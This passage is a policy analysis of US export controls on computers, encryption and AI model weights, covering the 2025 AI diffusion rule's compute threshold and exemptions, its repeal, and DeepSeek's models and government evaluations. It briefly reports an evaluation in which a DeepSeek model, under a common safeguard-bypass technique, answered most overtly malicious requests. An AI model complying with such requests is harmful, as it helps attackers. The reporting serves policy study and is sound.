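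The government generally justified the later increases by pointing to wide availability. A rule in the Federal Register (2000) called 28,000 MTOPS a "realistic and enforceable control level" because computers up to that speed were widely available. The White House had conceded in 1999 that it could not find a speed below which computers had no significant military uses. It relaxed controls on militarily useful computers because it thought it could not control them.

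The weakest justification was for raising the computer export threshold to 190,000 MTOPS. In December 2001 the President told Congress that ten companies would make servers of about that speed widely available by early 2002. GAO contacted all ten for *Export Controls* (2002) and found that only one, the American company Unisys, was producing such a server by May 2002. The process had begun with a letter from an industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports. Commerce officials said they had not done a foreign availability study because industry had made its case informally.

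The prediction was premature, but the trend behind it was real. By 2004 an ordinary new desktop ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so the 1996 limit of 7,000 would have covered many home computers. Congress had required the President to justify each increase in the limit with a report on foreign supply, military uses and the effect on national security. In practice, officials could accept industry's supply forecasts in these reports without seriously examining military uses or national security.

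Enforcement was also difficult. After 1996, exporters had to work out for themselves whether a Chinese buyer was civilian or military. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty over 17 computers sent illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. American inspectors could confirm a machine's location but not how it was being used, and China allowed no inspections until 1998. Courts played no visible part in the relaxation of computer controls, which was driven mostly by industry pressure and the difficulty of enforcement. Companies cited the threat of foreign manufacturers more than tier 3 countries actually bought from them.

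### How weights compare

Anyone can copy weights almost for free, as with encryption software, and no one can recall a published copy. Mistakes under the computer controls were easier to correct. When the US government learned that a Sun Microsystems machine had reached a Chinese military research institute in 1997, it got the machine back. Clinton's argument for regulating encryption by its function applies at least as well to weights, because billions of numbers are much harder for people to read than source code. However, the courts have yet to settle how far the First Amendment protects weights.

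The biggest difference between encryption and model weights is how hard it is to produce an equivalent. Researchers had published the main encryption algorithms, so a competent programmer could write a working version from the description, and many small firms could supply strong encryption. Seguridata Privada, a Mexican company founded in 1996, was selling Triple DES products by 1999. A developer who wants to match a leading American model has no such description to follow and, as BIS argued in the diffusion rule, must train its own model on thousands of advanced chips for months. Only a few developers can therefore produce weights comparable to the best.

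The cost of training makes a control on weights more promising than the encryption controls were, because a foreign equivalent may take longer to appear. But only the developer who trains the model bears that cost, and once the developer publishes the weights, a user in Brazil or Iran can get them for free. The control's effectiveness therefore depends on whether the few developers who can afford to train such a model publish its weights.

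Encryption also has a level beyond which more strength hardly matters. A foreign product with a sound 128-bit cipher gave its users nearly all the secrecy that any American product could. Models have no obvious equivalent of that level, so a better model may find software flaws that last year's cannot. Weights are more like computers in this respect, and withholding the best ones can still achieve something after weaker ones are widely available. The computer case also shows how easily a count of operations can stop reflecting what a machine can do for its user. The diffusion rule's threshold of 10^26 training operations has the same problem.

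Clinton's claim that exports do harm even where equivalents exist is harder to apply to model weights than to encryption. It made sense for encryption because intelligence agencies benefited when most people used weak products by default. A hostile intelligence service planning cyberattacks can find and download the best model available rather than rely on a default, so withholding an American model protects little if an equally good foreign one is online. The argument might still hold for careless criminals who use whatever is most convenient, but they are more likely to use a hosted chatbot than to run a large model on their own machines.

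## The diffusion rule's exemption for models no better than open ones

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) built similar reasoning into the diffusion rule. The rule controlled the weights of advanced closed-weight models but exempted those that BIS considered no better than the best open-weight model. BIS never enforced the rule, so the exemption was never tested in practice. But a few worked examples show that its wording would sometimes have defeated its purpose.

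### A limit on training operations

ECCN 4E091 covered the weights of unpublished models trained with at least 10^26 operations (additions and multiplications). BIS used this count as a proxy for performance, relying on research finding that a model's performance depends largely on its number of weights and the amount of data and computation used to train it. Researchers disagreed about whether developers should spend extra computation on more weights or more data, but BIS found a consensus that more computation goes with better performance if the architecture stays the same. BIS promised to consider better measures if they appeared.

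Counting operations is convenient for exporters. Developers set a computation budget before they start training, so they could have known in advance whether they would need a license, whereas a test of cyber skills has to wait until the model exists. But the same number of operations can produce quite different results, because developers use different architectures, data and training methods.

BIS explained the count with a simple example, a layer that connects each of I inputs to each of O outputs and so has N = I × O weights. To process one piece of data, the computer multiplies each weight by an input and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per weight, or 2N. It then works backwards to find how each weight should change to reduce the error, which takes another 4N. Training therefore takes 6N operations per piece of data, or 6ND for D pieces.

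A language model's data is measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A model with a trillion weights would reach the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens, since 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 is roughly 10^26. A model with half as many weights could train on twice as many tokens before reaching it. The formula 6ND is approximate and overestimates the operations for many large models, which use only some of their weights for each token.

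The count of training operations included fine-tuning but not collecting and selecting data. This left a possible loophole, since developers often train a new model on text generated by an older one, which may have taken far more computation to train. BIS therefore required developers to add the operations used to generate the text if more than ten percent of the training used unpublished text from a single model. If that model's weights were also unpublished, developers also had to add the operations used to train it.

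Suppose a developer trains a small model with 10^25 operations, mostly on text generated by a closed-weight model that was trained with 1.2 × 10^26. The developer must count both, for a total of more than 1.3 × 10^26 operations, so the small model needs a license. If an open-weight model had generated the text, the developer could have left that model's training out of the total, and the small model would probably have stayed below the threshold.

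### Who could receive the weights

The license requirement applied to every country. Under the regulation, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would presume denial only for end users that were headquartered, or whose parent company was headquartered, outside the United States and 18 listed allies and partners, although BIS wrote in one passage that it would presume denial for every application. BIS explained elsewhere that it would presume approval for the listed places. Most companies from those places would not have needed to apply, because a license exception covered them if they stored the weights securely.

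A company's headquarters often mattered more than where it kept the weights. Brazil was not on the list, so a Brazilian bank would probably have been refused a copy even for its branch in Tokyo. A German bank could have kept the same weights in São Paulo under the exception. The American developer could also have kept them there and sold the Brazilian bank access through an API. The Brazilian bank could then have used the model, but not altered it or run it privately.

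### Foreign models trained on US-controlled chips

BIS also claimed jurisdiction over some models that foreign companies trained abroad, using a foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to foreign goods made with specified American technology or equipment. BIS treated the data centre as a factory and its advanced chips as major components. If the chips were subject to the EAR and on a list of specified entries, any weights the data centre produced that met the definition in 4E091 were also subject to the EAR. This applied even if the developer finished the training on other chips.

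BIS reasoned that nobody could train a model above the threshold without advanced chips, and that many foreign developers were using chips made directly with US technology. It also warned cloud companies to be careful when helping to train such a model for a customer headquartered outside the listed places. They were supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the weights, because otherwise they might be helping it break the law.

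This provision could have made the control more effective by restricting foreign substitutes. A French company selling a closed-weight model to the Brazilian bank might have needed a license from BIS, as an American company would. But 4E091 excluded published weights, so a Chinese developer could train a model on the same kind of chips and publish its weights without a license.

### Why BIS did not set a lower threshold

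BIS argued that a control on models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations would be ineffective because companies already stored the weights of such models around the world and foreign developers offered them too. It expected foreign developers to keep releasing stronger models, so controls on all but the most advanced general-purpose models would remain ineffective. This is the traditional foreign availability argument, although the formal procedure did not apply to this control.

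The argument is plausible for most models but weaker for the best ones just below the threshold. BIS made the argument without naming any foreign models or comparing them with American ones. It also believed that developers of closed-weight models had private methods for getting more capability from the same amount of computation. If so, an American model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations could have been better than anything available abroad.

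Storing weights around the world does not mean that adversaries can get them. A copy on an American company's server in Singapore may be easier to steal than one that never left California, but it is not available in the way a published file is. BIS itself thought that developers closely held their most advanced closed-weight models.

A better defence of the threshold is that BIS was worried about the next generation of models. Government experts agreed that models trained with 10^26 operations would make dangerous activities significantly easier, and BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than that. A control starting at that level would affect few companies. It would also give officials and developers time to study each generation and develop safeguards before the weights spread, a benefit BIS claimed for the rule. On this view, the control was meant to delay the spread of dangerous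 capabilities, which could be worthwhile even if open-weight models later caught up.

### Would anyone steal a weaker model?

BIS used a different argument to exempt some models above the threshold. To reduce the cost to developers, it said it would not require a license for a closed-weight model less powerful than the best open-weight one. BIS reasoned that anyone planning to threaten US security could download the stronger model and so would have "no incentive to divert" the weaker one.

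The argument for the exemption is convincing if a thief wants general ability, for instance to write fraudulent emails in many languages. It is less convincing if a model that is weaker overall is better at the thief's particular task. For example, an American security company might train a closed-weight model on its private archive of software flaws and successful attacks. The model might score 60 out of 100 on each of nine general benchmarks and 95 on a test of breaking into networks, for an average of 63.5, while the best open-weight model scores 70 on all ten. The closed-weight model is weaker on average, but an intelligence service planning a cyberattack would much rather have it.

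The intelligence service could instead fine-tune the open-weight model on attacks, which would probably narrow the gap. But it would need good examples, and the company's archive is private. BIS recognised elsewhere in the rule that specialised training could make a model dangerous, describing how one trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences could help non-experts make weapons. Yet 4E091 did not set a lower threshold for such models, so many of them would have fallen outside the control and needed no exemption.

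Some thieves would want a closed-weight model even if open models were just as capable. If a bank uses the model to detect intrusions, an attacker with a copy can practise against it until an attack goes unnoticed. A stolen model might also reveal confidential information from its training data. BIS's argument does not cover these cases, because it concerns people who want to use a model's capabilities.

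These examples support narrowing the exemption rather than removing it. The most advanced models are mostly general ones, and a model that is better at programming is usually better at finding software flaws. For such models, a free and stronger alternative would remove most of the incentive to steal. BIS could have kept the exemption for them while requiring a license for models that were specially trained for attacks or did unusually well on a cyber test. Its separate rules against prohibited users and uses also still applied to exempt weights, which provided some protection.

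### What Note 2 exempted

The preamble, the explanation BIS published alongside the regulation, described the exemption as covering any closed-weight model that the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, and the Department of Energy determined was less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model. The regulation itself used a different test, set out in Note 2 to ECCN 4E091.

Under Note 2, officials would first identify the most advanced published model. They would then estimate how many operations it would take to train a model "as capable, according to an aggregate of widely used benchmarks", using the most efficient published methods. Any closed-weight model trained with fewer operations was exempt. Because 4E091 began at 10^26 operations, the effective threshold was the higher of 10^26 and the Note 2 number. No open-weight model was known to exceed 10^26, so the exemption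 may have made no difference at first.

Suppose someone then publishes a better model, and matching it would take 3 × 10^26 operations. A closed-weight model trained with 2 × 10^26 is exempt, while one trained with 4 × 10^26 still needs a license. But the results under Note 2 differ from those under the preamble whenever a developer is unusually efficient or wasteful:

| Operations used for the closed-weight model | Compared with the best open-weight model | Result under the preamble | Result under Note 2 |
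|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 | Weaker | Exempt | Exempt |
| 2 × 10^26, with better private methods | Stronger | Controlled | Exempt |
| 4 × 10^26, with poor methods | Weaker | Exempt | Controlled |
| 4 × 10^26 | Stronger | Controlled | Controlled |

The stronger model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations is the most troubling case. A thief would have had a strong reason to steal it, since nothing as good was available for free, yet its developer could have exported it without a license. Such a model was a realistic possibility, because BIS thought private methods were one reason closed-weight models were ahead. Courts normally follow a regulation when its preamble conflicts with it, so an exporter could have relied on Note 2.

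The number would also have been difficult to estimate. Officials would have had to work out how many operations a hypothetical developer would need using the best published methods. They could not rely on the number that the open-weight model's own developer used, because that developer may have been wasteful or may have had private methods. They could hardly have trained a huge model to find out, so they would have had to extrapolate from smaller ones. If their estimate of 3 × 10^26 could be wrong by a factor of two, the true figure might be anywhere from 1.5 × 10^26 to 6 × 10^26, and both models in the example would be within the margin of error.

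Exporters could classify a model as exempt themselves only by relying on guidance from BIS or on a technical opinion from the AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, "should such opinions have been published". Their own benchmarks were not enough, and without such guidance or an opinion they had to ask BIS for a classification. In the notes and its explanation of them, BIS did not name the most advanced open-weight model or give a starting number. It is unclear whether the institute and the department ever issued a comparison, but exporters never needed one because BIS abandoned the rule before they had to comply.

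### A number that should not decrease

As training methods improve, the number of operations needed to match a given model tends to fall. BIS wrote in Note 2 that, to give exporters certainty, its number "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements". Without this provision, a company could have exported a model legally and then needed a license to export it to the next customer because a researcher had published a better training method.

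But the provision could also have exempted models that were clearly better than any open-weight one. In the example, matching the best open-weight model takes 3 × 10^26 operations. Suppose researchers then publish a method that halves this to 1.5 × 10^26. The threshold stays at 3 × 10^26, so a company could use the method with 2.9 × 10^26 operations and freely export the resulting model. That model would previously have taken 5.8 × 10^26 operations, and nothing comparable is available for download.

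BIS could have let the exemption threshold fall for new models while still exempting those that had already qualified. Exporters would have kept their certainty about existing models, and officials would not have had to exempt much stronger new models because of an outdated estimate.

The threshold could also have stayed too low. Suppose a developer uses the new method to publish a stronger open-weight model, one that would have taken 5 × 10^26 operations with the old method but takes only 2.5 × 10^26 with the new one. On the most natural reading of Note 2, the threshold stays at 3 × 10^26 because the new model took fewer operations than that. A closed-weight model trained earlier with 4 × 10^26 operations is now worse than the open-weight one but still needs a license. One could instead read the note to mean that officials should ignore improvements in methods, which would raise the threshold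 to 5 × 10^26, but that is hard to reconcile with the reference to the most efficient published methods.

Oddly, the result would depend on how much the foreign open-weight developer disclosed. If it published the weights but not the new method, officials would have to base their estimate on the old method. The threshold would then rise to 5 × 10^26, and BIS would exempt more American models.

Note 2 would have worked much better if open-weight models improved mainly because developers used more computation. Suppose its threshold started at 3 × 10^26 operations and tripled every year. A closed-weight model trained with 9 × 10^26 operations would stay under control for one year, and one trained with 2.7 × 10^27 for two. The control would last roughly as long as open-weight models took to catch up. That would be much less reliable if progress came from better methods. In January 2025, the Chinese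 developer DeepSeek published a strong model that relied largely on better methods and was trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations.

### Altered versions of open-weight models

Companies often download an open-weight model, train it further and keep the result private. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not want ordinary fine-tuning to bring such a model under control, so Note 1 allowed extra training of up to 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the number in Note 2, whichever was higher. In the preamble, BIS gave the fixed limit as 2 × 10^25. The preamble's figure looks like a drafting mistake, since 2.5 × 10^25 is exactly a quarter of the main threshold.

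The discrepancy would rarely have mattered. 4E091 applied only to models that had reached 10^26 operations in total, and once the number in Note 2 passed 10^26, the 25 percent limit would have replaced both fixed figures. It would matter, however, if a company added 2.4 × 10^25 operations to an open-weight model trained with 9 × 10^25, for a total of 1.14 × 10^26. Assuming that matching the open model also takes 9 × 10^25 operations, the company needs a license under the preamble, where the limit is a quarter of the Note 2 number, or 2.25 × 10^25, but not under Note 1, where the limit is 2.5 × 10^25.

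The size of the allowance is a bigger problem. If matching the best open-weight model takes 3 × 10^26 operations, a company can add 7.5 × 10^25, which is three-quarters of the basic threshold of 10^26. It could use all of that to train the model to attack networks. The result might be far better at cyberattacks than anything available for download, but Note 1 would still exempt it because it was built from an open-weight model.

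BIS presumably assumed that a relatively small amount of extra training would change a model relatively little. That is reasonable for general ability, which comes mostly from the original training, but less so for a specific skill, which a developer can often improve a great deal with a small fraction of the original computation. A thief would have had good reason to prefer a model improved in this way to the free one.

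### How the exemption compares with the legal test

Part 768, the foreign availability procedure, counts only substitutes from a non-US source, which makes little sense for files that anyone can download. Under the exemption in Note 2, officials would have compared closed-weight models with the best open-weight model, whoever had published it. An American company could therefore have freed its own closed-weight models from control by publishing an equally capable open-weight model.

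BIS also had no need to investigate quantities, because only published models counted. A closed-weight foreign model made no difference under Note 2, however good it was. If a Chinese company sold a model to the Chinese military without publishing it, the model would be available to an adversary and might well pass the foreign availability test, but Note 2 would give an American exporter no relief.

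The two tests differ most in how they judge quality. Part 768 requires a comparison of every attribute relevant to the purpose of the control, and one of BIS's reasons for controlling weights was to prevent advanced cyberattacks. Note 2 relied on an aggregate of widely used benchmarks, and applied them only to open-weight models to calculate the threshold. An exporter only had to report how many operations it had used to train its model, so even an exceptional ability to break into networks would make no difference under Note 2.

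The threshold could be too low or too high. If someone published an open-weight model that was mediocre overall but excellent at cyberattacks, the threshold would not rise, and BIS would keep restricting closed-weight models that were no more useful to an attacker. A developer could also inflate an open-weight model's scores by training it on questions similar to those in the benchmarks. The threshold would then rise, and BIS would exempt closed-weight models that were in fact better than the open-weight one.

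BIS's use of general benchmarks has some advantages over relying on cyber tests. General benchmarks are public and cover several abilities, so a single flawed test matters less. The results of many cyber tests depend heavily on the tools and time that testers give the model, and the government may not want to publish the most realistic tests. Still, BIS could have combined the two by using general benchmarks to set the threshold and then asking exporters near or below it for a cyber evaluation. This would have burdened only the few companies that train models of this size.

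The exemption had a clear advantage over Part 768 because nobody had to prove a case from scratch for each closed-weight model. Once officials updated the number, every exporter whose model fell below it would benefit. The exemption also applied even though BIS controlled weights for regional stability, a reason that Part 768 does not cover. BIS had therefore accepted in its own regulation that availability could make this kind of control pointless, though the law did not oblige it to use the Part 768 procedure. But the exemption still depended on how quickly officials updated the number, and BIS set no deadline for them.

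### The end of the rule

BIS put the diffusion rule into effect on January 13, 2025, but gave exporters until May 15 to comply with most of it and until January 2026 to meet the security conditions for storing weights under the license exception. In May 2025, before the first deadline, Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The law firm listed the control on model weights among the provisions affected.

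Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* quotes a BIS statement calling the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and saying it would hold back American innovation. BIS promised a much simpler replacement. Morrison Foerster says industry and US allies had also protested about the rule's effects. Much of the rule concerned chips, including limits on how many most countries could buy. The complaints about complexity apply reasonably well to Note 2, which involves hypothetical training runs, but they do not depend on whether open-weight models had caught up with closed ones.

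The announcement left the rule's text in the EAR. For the next 18 months, exporters faced a regulation that BIS had said it would not enforce but had not yet replaced. Morrison Foerster notes that this left companies unsure about the parts of the rule that restated earlier BIS guidance.

The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the diffusion rule and removed ECCN 4E091 in November 2026, as part of a new rule that mainly concerned remote access to advanced chips. According to Morrison Foerster, the bureau kept a few parts of the diffusion rule, including a license exception for companies that manufacture chips and the worldwide reach of its controls on advanced chips made abroad with US technology.

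According to Gayed (2026) in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investor newsletter, the repeal also deleted related provisions, including the foreign direct product rule for weights, the warning to cloud companies and the definition of "model weights". Gayed welcomes the repeal and argues that regulating weights had pushed allied governments towards non-US hardware suppliers, but gives no example of a government that switched because of the controls on weights.

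With 4E091 gone, American companies no longer face a general license requirement for advanced closed-weight models. But they have also lost the exemption in Note 2, which freed a closed-weight model from that requirement if a better model was available for download. If BIS requires a license for a particular company's weights, that company can no longer rely on the exemption.

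## DeepSeek's releases and the rule's assumptions

BIS assumed three things in the diffusion rule: that open-weight models were behind closed ones, that more computation went with better performance, and that training an advanced model required thousands of advanced chips. Two models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek tested all three assumptions. DeepSeek (2025) lists V3 as released on December 26, 2024, less than three weeks before the rule took effect, and R1 on January 20, 2025, a week after.

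### What DeepSeek published

V3 is a "mixture-of-experts" model, which uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 2.788 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H800 chips at a cost of about $5.5 million, according to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025). R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. DeepSeek claimed that R1 performed on par with o1, then OpenAI's leading reasoning model.

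In April 2026, DeepSeek published previews of two larger updates, V4-Pro and V4-Flash, and described them in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). It released the final V4-Pro in August. Its latest model is a revised V4.1-Flash from October 17, which *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) included in its survey of new open models.

DeepSeek releases most of its weights under the MIT license, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). That license lets anyone use, alter, copy and sell them as long as they keep the copyright notice, so weights released under it count as "published" under the EAR.

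BIS's formula, 6ND, approximates the number of operations used to train each model. For V3, N is 37 billion active weights and D is 14.8 trillion training tokens, so the estimate is 6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

| Model | Weights (active) | Training tokens | Operations by 6ND |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 671 billion (37 billion) | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| V4-Flash | 284 billion (13 billion) | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
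| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |

Training V3 took about a thirtieth of the diffusion rule's threshold of 10^26 operations, and training V4-Pro took about a tenth. These figures leave out the later stages of training and some of the arithmetic in the models' attention layers, but those would have to be enormous for either model to reach the threshold. The choice of which weights to count matters more. An official who multiplied by all 1.6 trillion of V4-Pro's weights, instead of only those used for each token, would get 3.2 × 10^26 and wrongly conclude that the model was over the threshold.

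### Note 2 and a cheaply trained model

Note 2 exempted closed-weight models trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best published model. Suppose officials had decided in February 2025 that the best published model was R1, which DeepSeek built on V3. DeepSeek had described its methods publicly, so on a literal reading the threshold could hardly have been much higher than the 3.3 × 10^24 operations used to train V3. R1's additional training would have had to take 29 times as many operations as V3's to bring the total to 10^26.

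But ECCN 4E091 covered only models trained with at least 10^26 operations, so an exemption for models trained with fewer than 3.3 × 10^24 exempted nothing. An American company might have spent 1.5 × 10^26 operations training a closed-weight model that, because of poor methods, was weaker than R1. The Brazilian bank could have downloaded R1 for free, and so could anyone tempted to steal the company's weights. BIS wrote the exemption for this situation, yet the company would still have needed a license.

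The provision that the number "should not decrease" would not have extended the exemption to any model, because it would only have preserved an earlier, higher number, and BIS knew of no open-weight model above 10^26 operations. Even if officials had ignored recent improvements and estimated the compute R1 would have needed with older methods, those methods would have to be about 30 times less efficient than DeepSeek's for the exemption to cover any model.

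Lawyers writing about the rule described the exemption differently. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* follows the literal reading, in which the exemption depends on a count of operations. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* follows the preamble and says that closed-weight models less powerful than the best open ones were not controlled, even above 10^26 operations. On that view, the American company in the example could have exported its model. *The Parting Blow*, another law firm's commentary, also describes a count of operations but predicts that it will "float upwards" as developers publish better models. It does not discuss what happens if a developer publishes a better model that took less computation.

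BIS could have settled the question with guidance, but there is no sign that it ever applied Note 2 to DeepSeek. A cautious exporter would probably have followed the literal reading, although the preamble is better evidence of what BIS wanted.

### Capability and computation

V3 also casts doubt on the idea that training operations are a good proxy for performance. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) compares V3's base version with Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open-weight model from the American company Meta. Llama has 11 times as many active weights, but V3 did much better on multilingual, programming and mathematics tests.

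The V4 models are a cleaner example because DeepSeek made all the models being compared. V4-Flash came about 16 months after V3 and, by 6ND, took about a quarter fewer operations to train. Yet in *DeepSeek-V4* the company reports that the base version of V4-Flash beat the base version of V3.2, a successor to V3, on most of its internal benchmarks.

BIS had not ruled this out, since its claim about computation held only for a fixed architecture, and DeepSeek changed the architecture. V4-Pro, which took almost four times as many operations as V4-Flash, is better at factual knowledge and the hardest agentic tasks. More computation still improves a model when the developer holds everything else constant. But the amount of computation is much less useful for comparing an American company's model with a Chinese one, and an exemption based on operations relies on that comparison.

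Reasoning models add another difficulty. IFP's *The H20 Problem* explains that models such as o1 and R1 can improve their answers by using large amounts of computation after training. A count of training operations does not include that computation. At its highest reasoning setting, V4-Flash does about as well as V4-Pro on reasoning tests if it has more time to reason, so someone with plenty of chips can partly make up for a less capable model by running it for longer.

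The threshold could therefore have missed dangerous models as well as catching harmless ones. An American developer could have trained a closed-weight model using V3's published methods and 30 times as many operations, for a total of 9.9 × 10^25, just below the threshold. The model would presumably have been much better than V3, and the developer could have exported it without a license.

### What the government's tests found

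The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. BIS had intended it to help decide which closed-weight models were weaker than the best open-weight model. CAISI never had to do so under the rule, but it has since published much the same kind of comparison.

In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported results for R1, an updated R1 and V3.1. CAISI compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and open-weight gpt-oss, and with Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that it built privately with universities and other agencies. The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more.

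CAISI also tested whether the models would help with malicious requests. When testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, the most secure DeepSeek model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. NIST presents this as a shortcoming, which it is for a business, but an attacker may get more help from a mediocre model that complies than from a more capable hosted model that refuses.

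The announcement has a promotional tone and quotes the Commerce Secretary saying that "American AI dominates". CAISI was also carrying out a presidential plan that called for evaluations of Chinese models. But CAISI's next evaluation, CAISI (2026), is more detailed and includes some precautions against bias. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model correctly.

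CAISI tested V4-Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks in five fields. These are some of the results:

| Test | V4-Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Software, private test (PortBench) | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
| Software, public test (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
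| Overall score | 800 ± 28 | 749 ± 46 | 999 ± 27 | 1260 ± 28 |

The cyber test has 285 difficult "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text. V4-Pro solved fewer than half as many as GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, and did no better than the much cheaper GPT-5.4 mini.

CAISI calculated the overall scores with a method from educational testing. The method estimates an ability θ_i for each model i and a difficulty δ_j for each task j, and takes the model's chance of solving the task to be σ(θ_i − δ_j), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). On the scale CAISI reports, each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 leads V4-Pro by 460 points, so its odds are about 12 times as high. If V4-Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

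CAISI fitted trends to such scores and concluded that V4-Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek, using reasoning benchmarks, estimated three to six months. The difference probably comes from the choice of tests, since V4-Pro is close to the American models on well-known public benchmarks but much further behind on CAISI's private ones, which developers cannot prepare for. This is a good reason to distrust an exemption that relies on "widely used benchmarks", as Note 2 did.

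The cyber result is somewhat uncertain because CAISI ran V4-Pro on only some of the challenges and estimated its score on the rest with the same statistical method, which assumes that tasks hard for one model are hard for all. CAISI also gave every model the same simple tools and a fixed budget. A skilled attacker who used better tools, made more attempts and trained the model further on real attacks might narrow the gap.

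BIS was therefore right that open-weight models were behind, at least in DeepSeek's case, and they were still behind more than a year later. Even with these results, BIS's exemption would have been hard to apply. V4-Pro scored slightly higher overall than GPT-5.4 mini, so under the preamble's test OpenAI could have asked to export GPT-5.4 mini freely. But the margins of error overlap, and the two models are level in cyber.

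### Whether DeepSeek needed American chips

V3's training run suggests that DeepSeek needed advanced chips, although many people took the model as proof that a Chinese company could do without them. The run used 2.788 million chip-hours, or about two months of continuous work for 2,000 chips. That is roughly the "thousands" of chips that BIS thought necessary, though for less time than it expected. DeepSeek used the H800, a powerful American-designed chip that Nvidia had made for China to comply with the 2022 controls and that BIS restricted only in October 2023. V3 is evidence that the early controls let powerful chips reach China and that DeepSeek used them well, but it is weak evidence of what a developer without such chips could do.

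Chinese chips have since taken over some of the work. According to a Shenzhen government announcement reported in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026), a team led by Huawei used about 1,000 of the company's Ascend 910C chips in June 2026 for post-training on the 1.6-trillion-weight V4 model. Post-training refines a model that has already learned most of what it knows, and takes far less computation than the original training. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) noted that Chinese chipmakers were doing well at running finished models but still struggling with training.

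DeepSeek now runs V4.1-Flash on Ascend chips and has released the code it uses for this, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). It reportedly also plans to use Huawei's next chips as the core hardware for training its V5 model, according to Li (2026) in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*. If that works, the assumption about chips will be much harder to defend than it was in January 2025.

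### The distillation dispute

Some American developers argue that DeepSeek caught up partly by distilling closed American models without permission. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, and it is common and often innocent. DeepSeek made V4 by training separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and programming and then distilling them into one. American companies also train models on DeepSeek's outputs; Brand and Lambert cite Nvidia's Nemotron models as an example.

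OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence of this, but did not publish the evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek of using fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude models, partly to collect examples of reasoning and partly to have Claude grade answers. DeepSeek had told the reviewers of its 2025 *Nature* paper that R1 did not learn by copying OpenAI's reasoning. It acknowledged that V3's training data, which came from the web, could include text written by OpenAI's models.

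Anthropic could see its own traffic, so its account is reasonably good evidence that the exchanges took place, but weaker evidence of how much they helped. If each exchange produced 10,000 tokens, the total would be 1.5 billion, less than 0.005 percent of the 33 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. A small amount of well-chosen material can matter a lot late in training, particularly if it shows a model how to reason, but nobody outside DeepSeek can say how good V4 would have been without it. DeepSeek could also have used other accounts or distilled other companies' models.

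On these figures, the diffusion rule's provision on text generated by other models would not have applied. For V4-Pro, the provision's ten percent minimum would be about 3.3 trillion tokens, over 2,000 times the amount in the example.

A control on weights would not have prevented this distillation. Distilling a model requires only its answers, which can be obtained through an API, and BIS deliberately left API access uncontrolled. An American developer could keep its weights secure and still help a Chinese rival by selling it those answers.

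### Is a distilled model foreign?

V4 is probably a foreign product under Part 768 because DeepSeek is a Chinese company outside US jurisdiction, though an official might hesitate to treat it as one if DeepSeek relied on American chips and American models' outputs. Such reliance matters mainly if the United States could use it to cut off the supply, which it cannot do for a file that people have already downloaded.

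The diffusion rule's foreign direct product rule would not have changed this, because V3 and V4 took too few operations to train to meet the definition in 4E091, and DeepSeek had published both models.

A better objection to counting such models is that copying would then undermine the control twice. If a Chinese developer copied an American model's abilities and published the result, an adversary would get a substitute. The American model would also be freed from control, which would soon make the original easier to steal. A similar problem arose in the 1990s, when Goodman's team argued for relaxing computer controls because American machines were leaking abroad.

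But a control should depend on what an adversary can actually obtain. Refusing to count V4 as foreign availability because it learned from Claude would punish the copying without taking V4 away from anyone. The American contribution matters for predicting how soon the next foreign model will arrive. If DeepSeek depends on American outputs and chips, then blocking fraudulent accounts and enforcing the chip controls could delay that model and keep a control on American weights useful for longer. Those measures would add little delay if DeepSeek would have done nearly as well alone.

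### Two readings of the case

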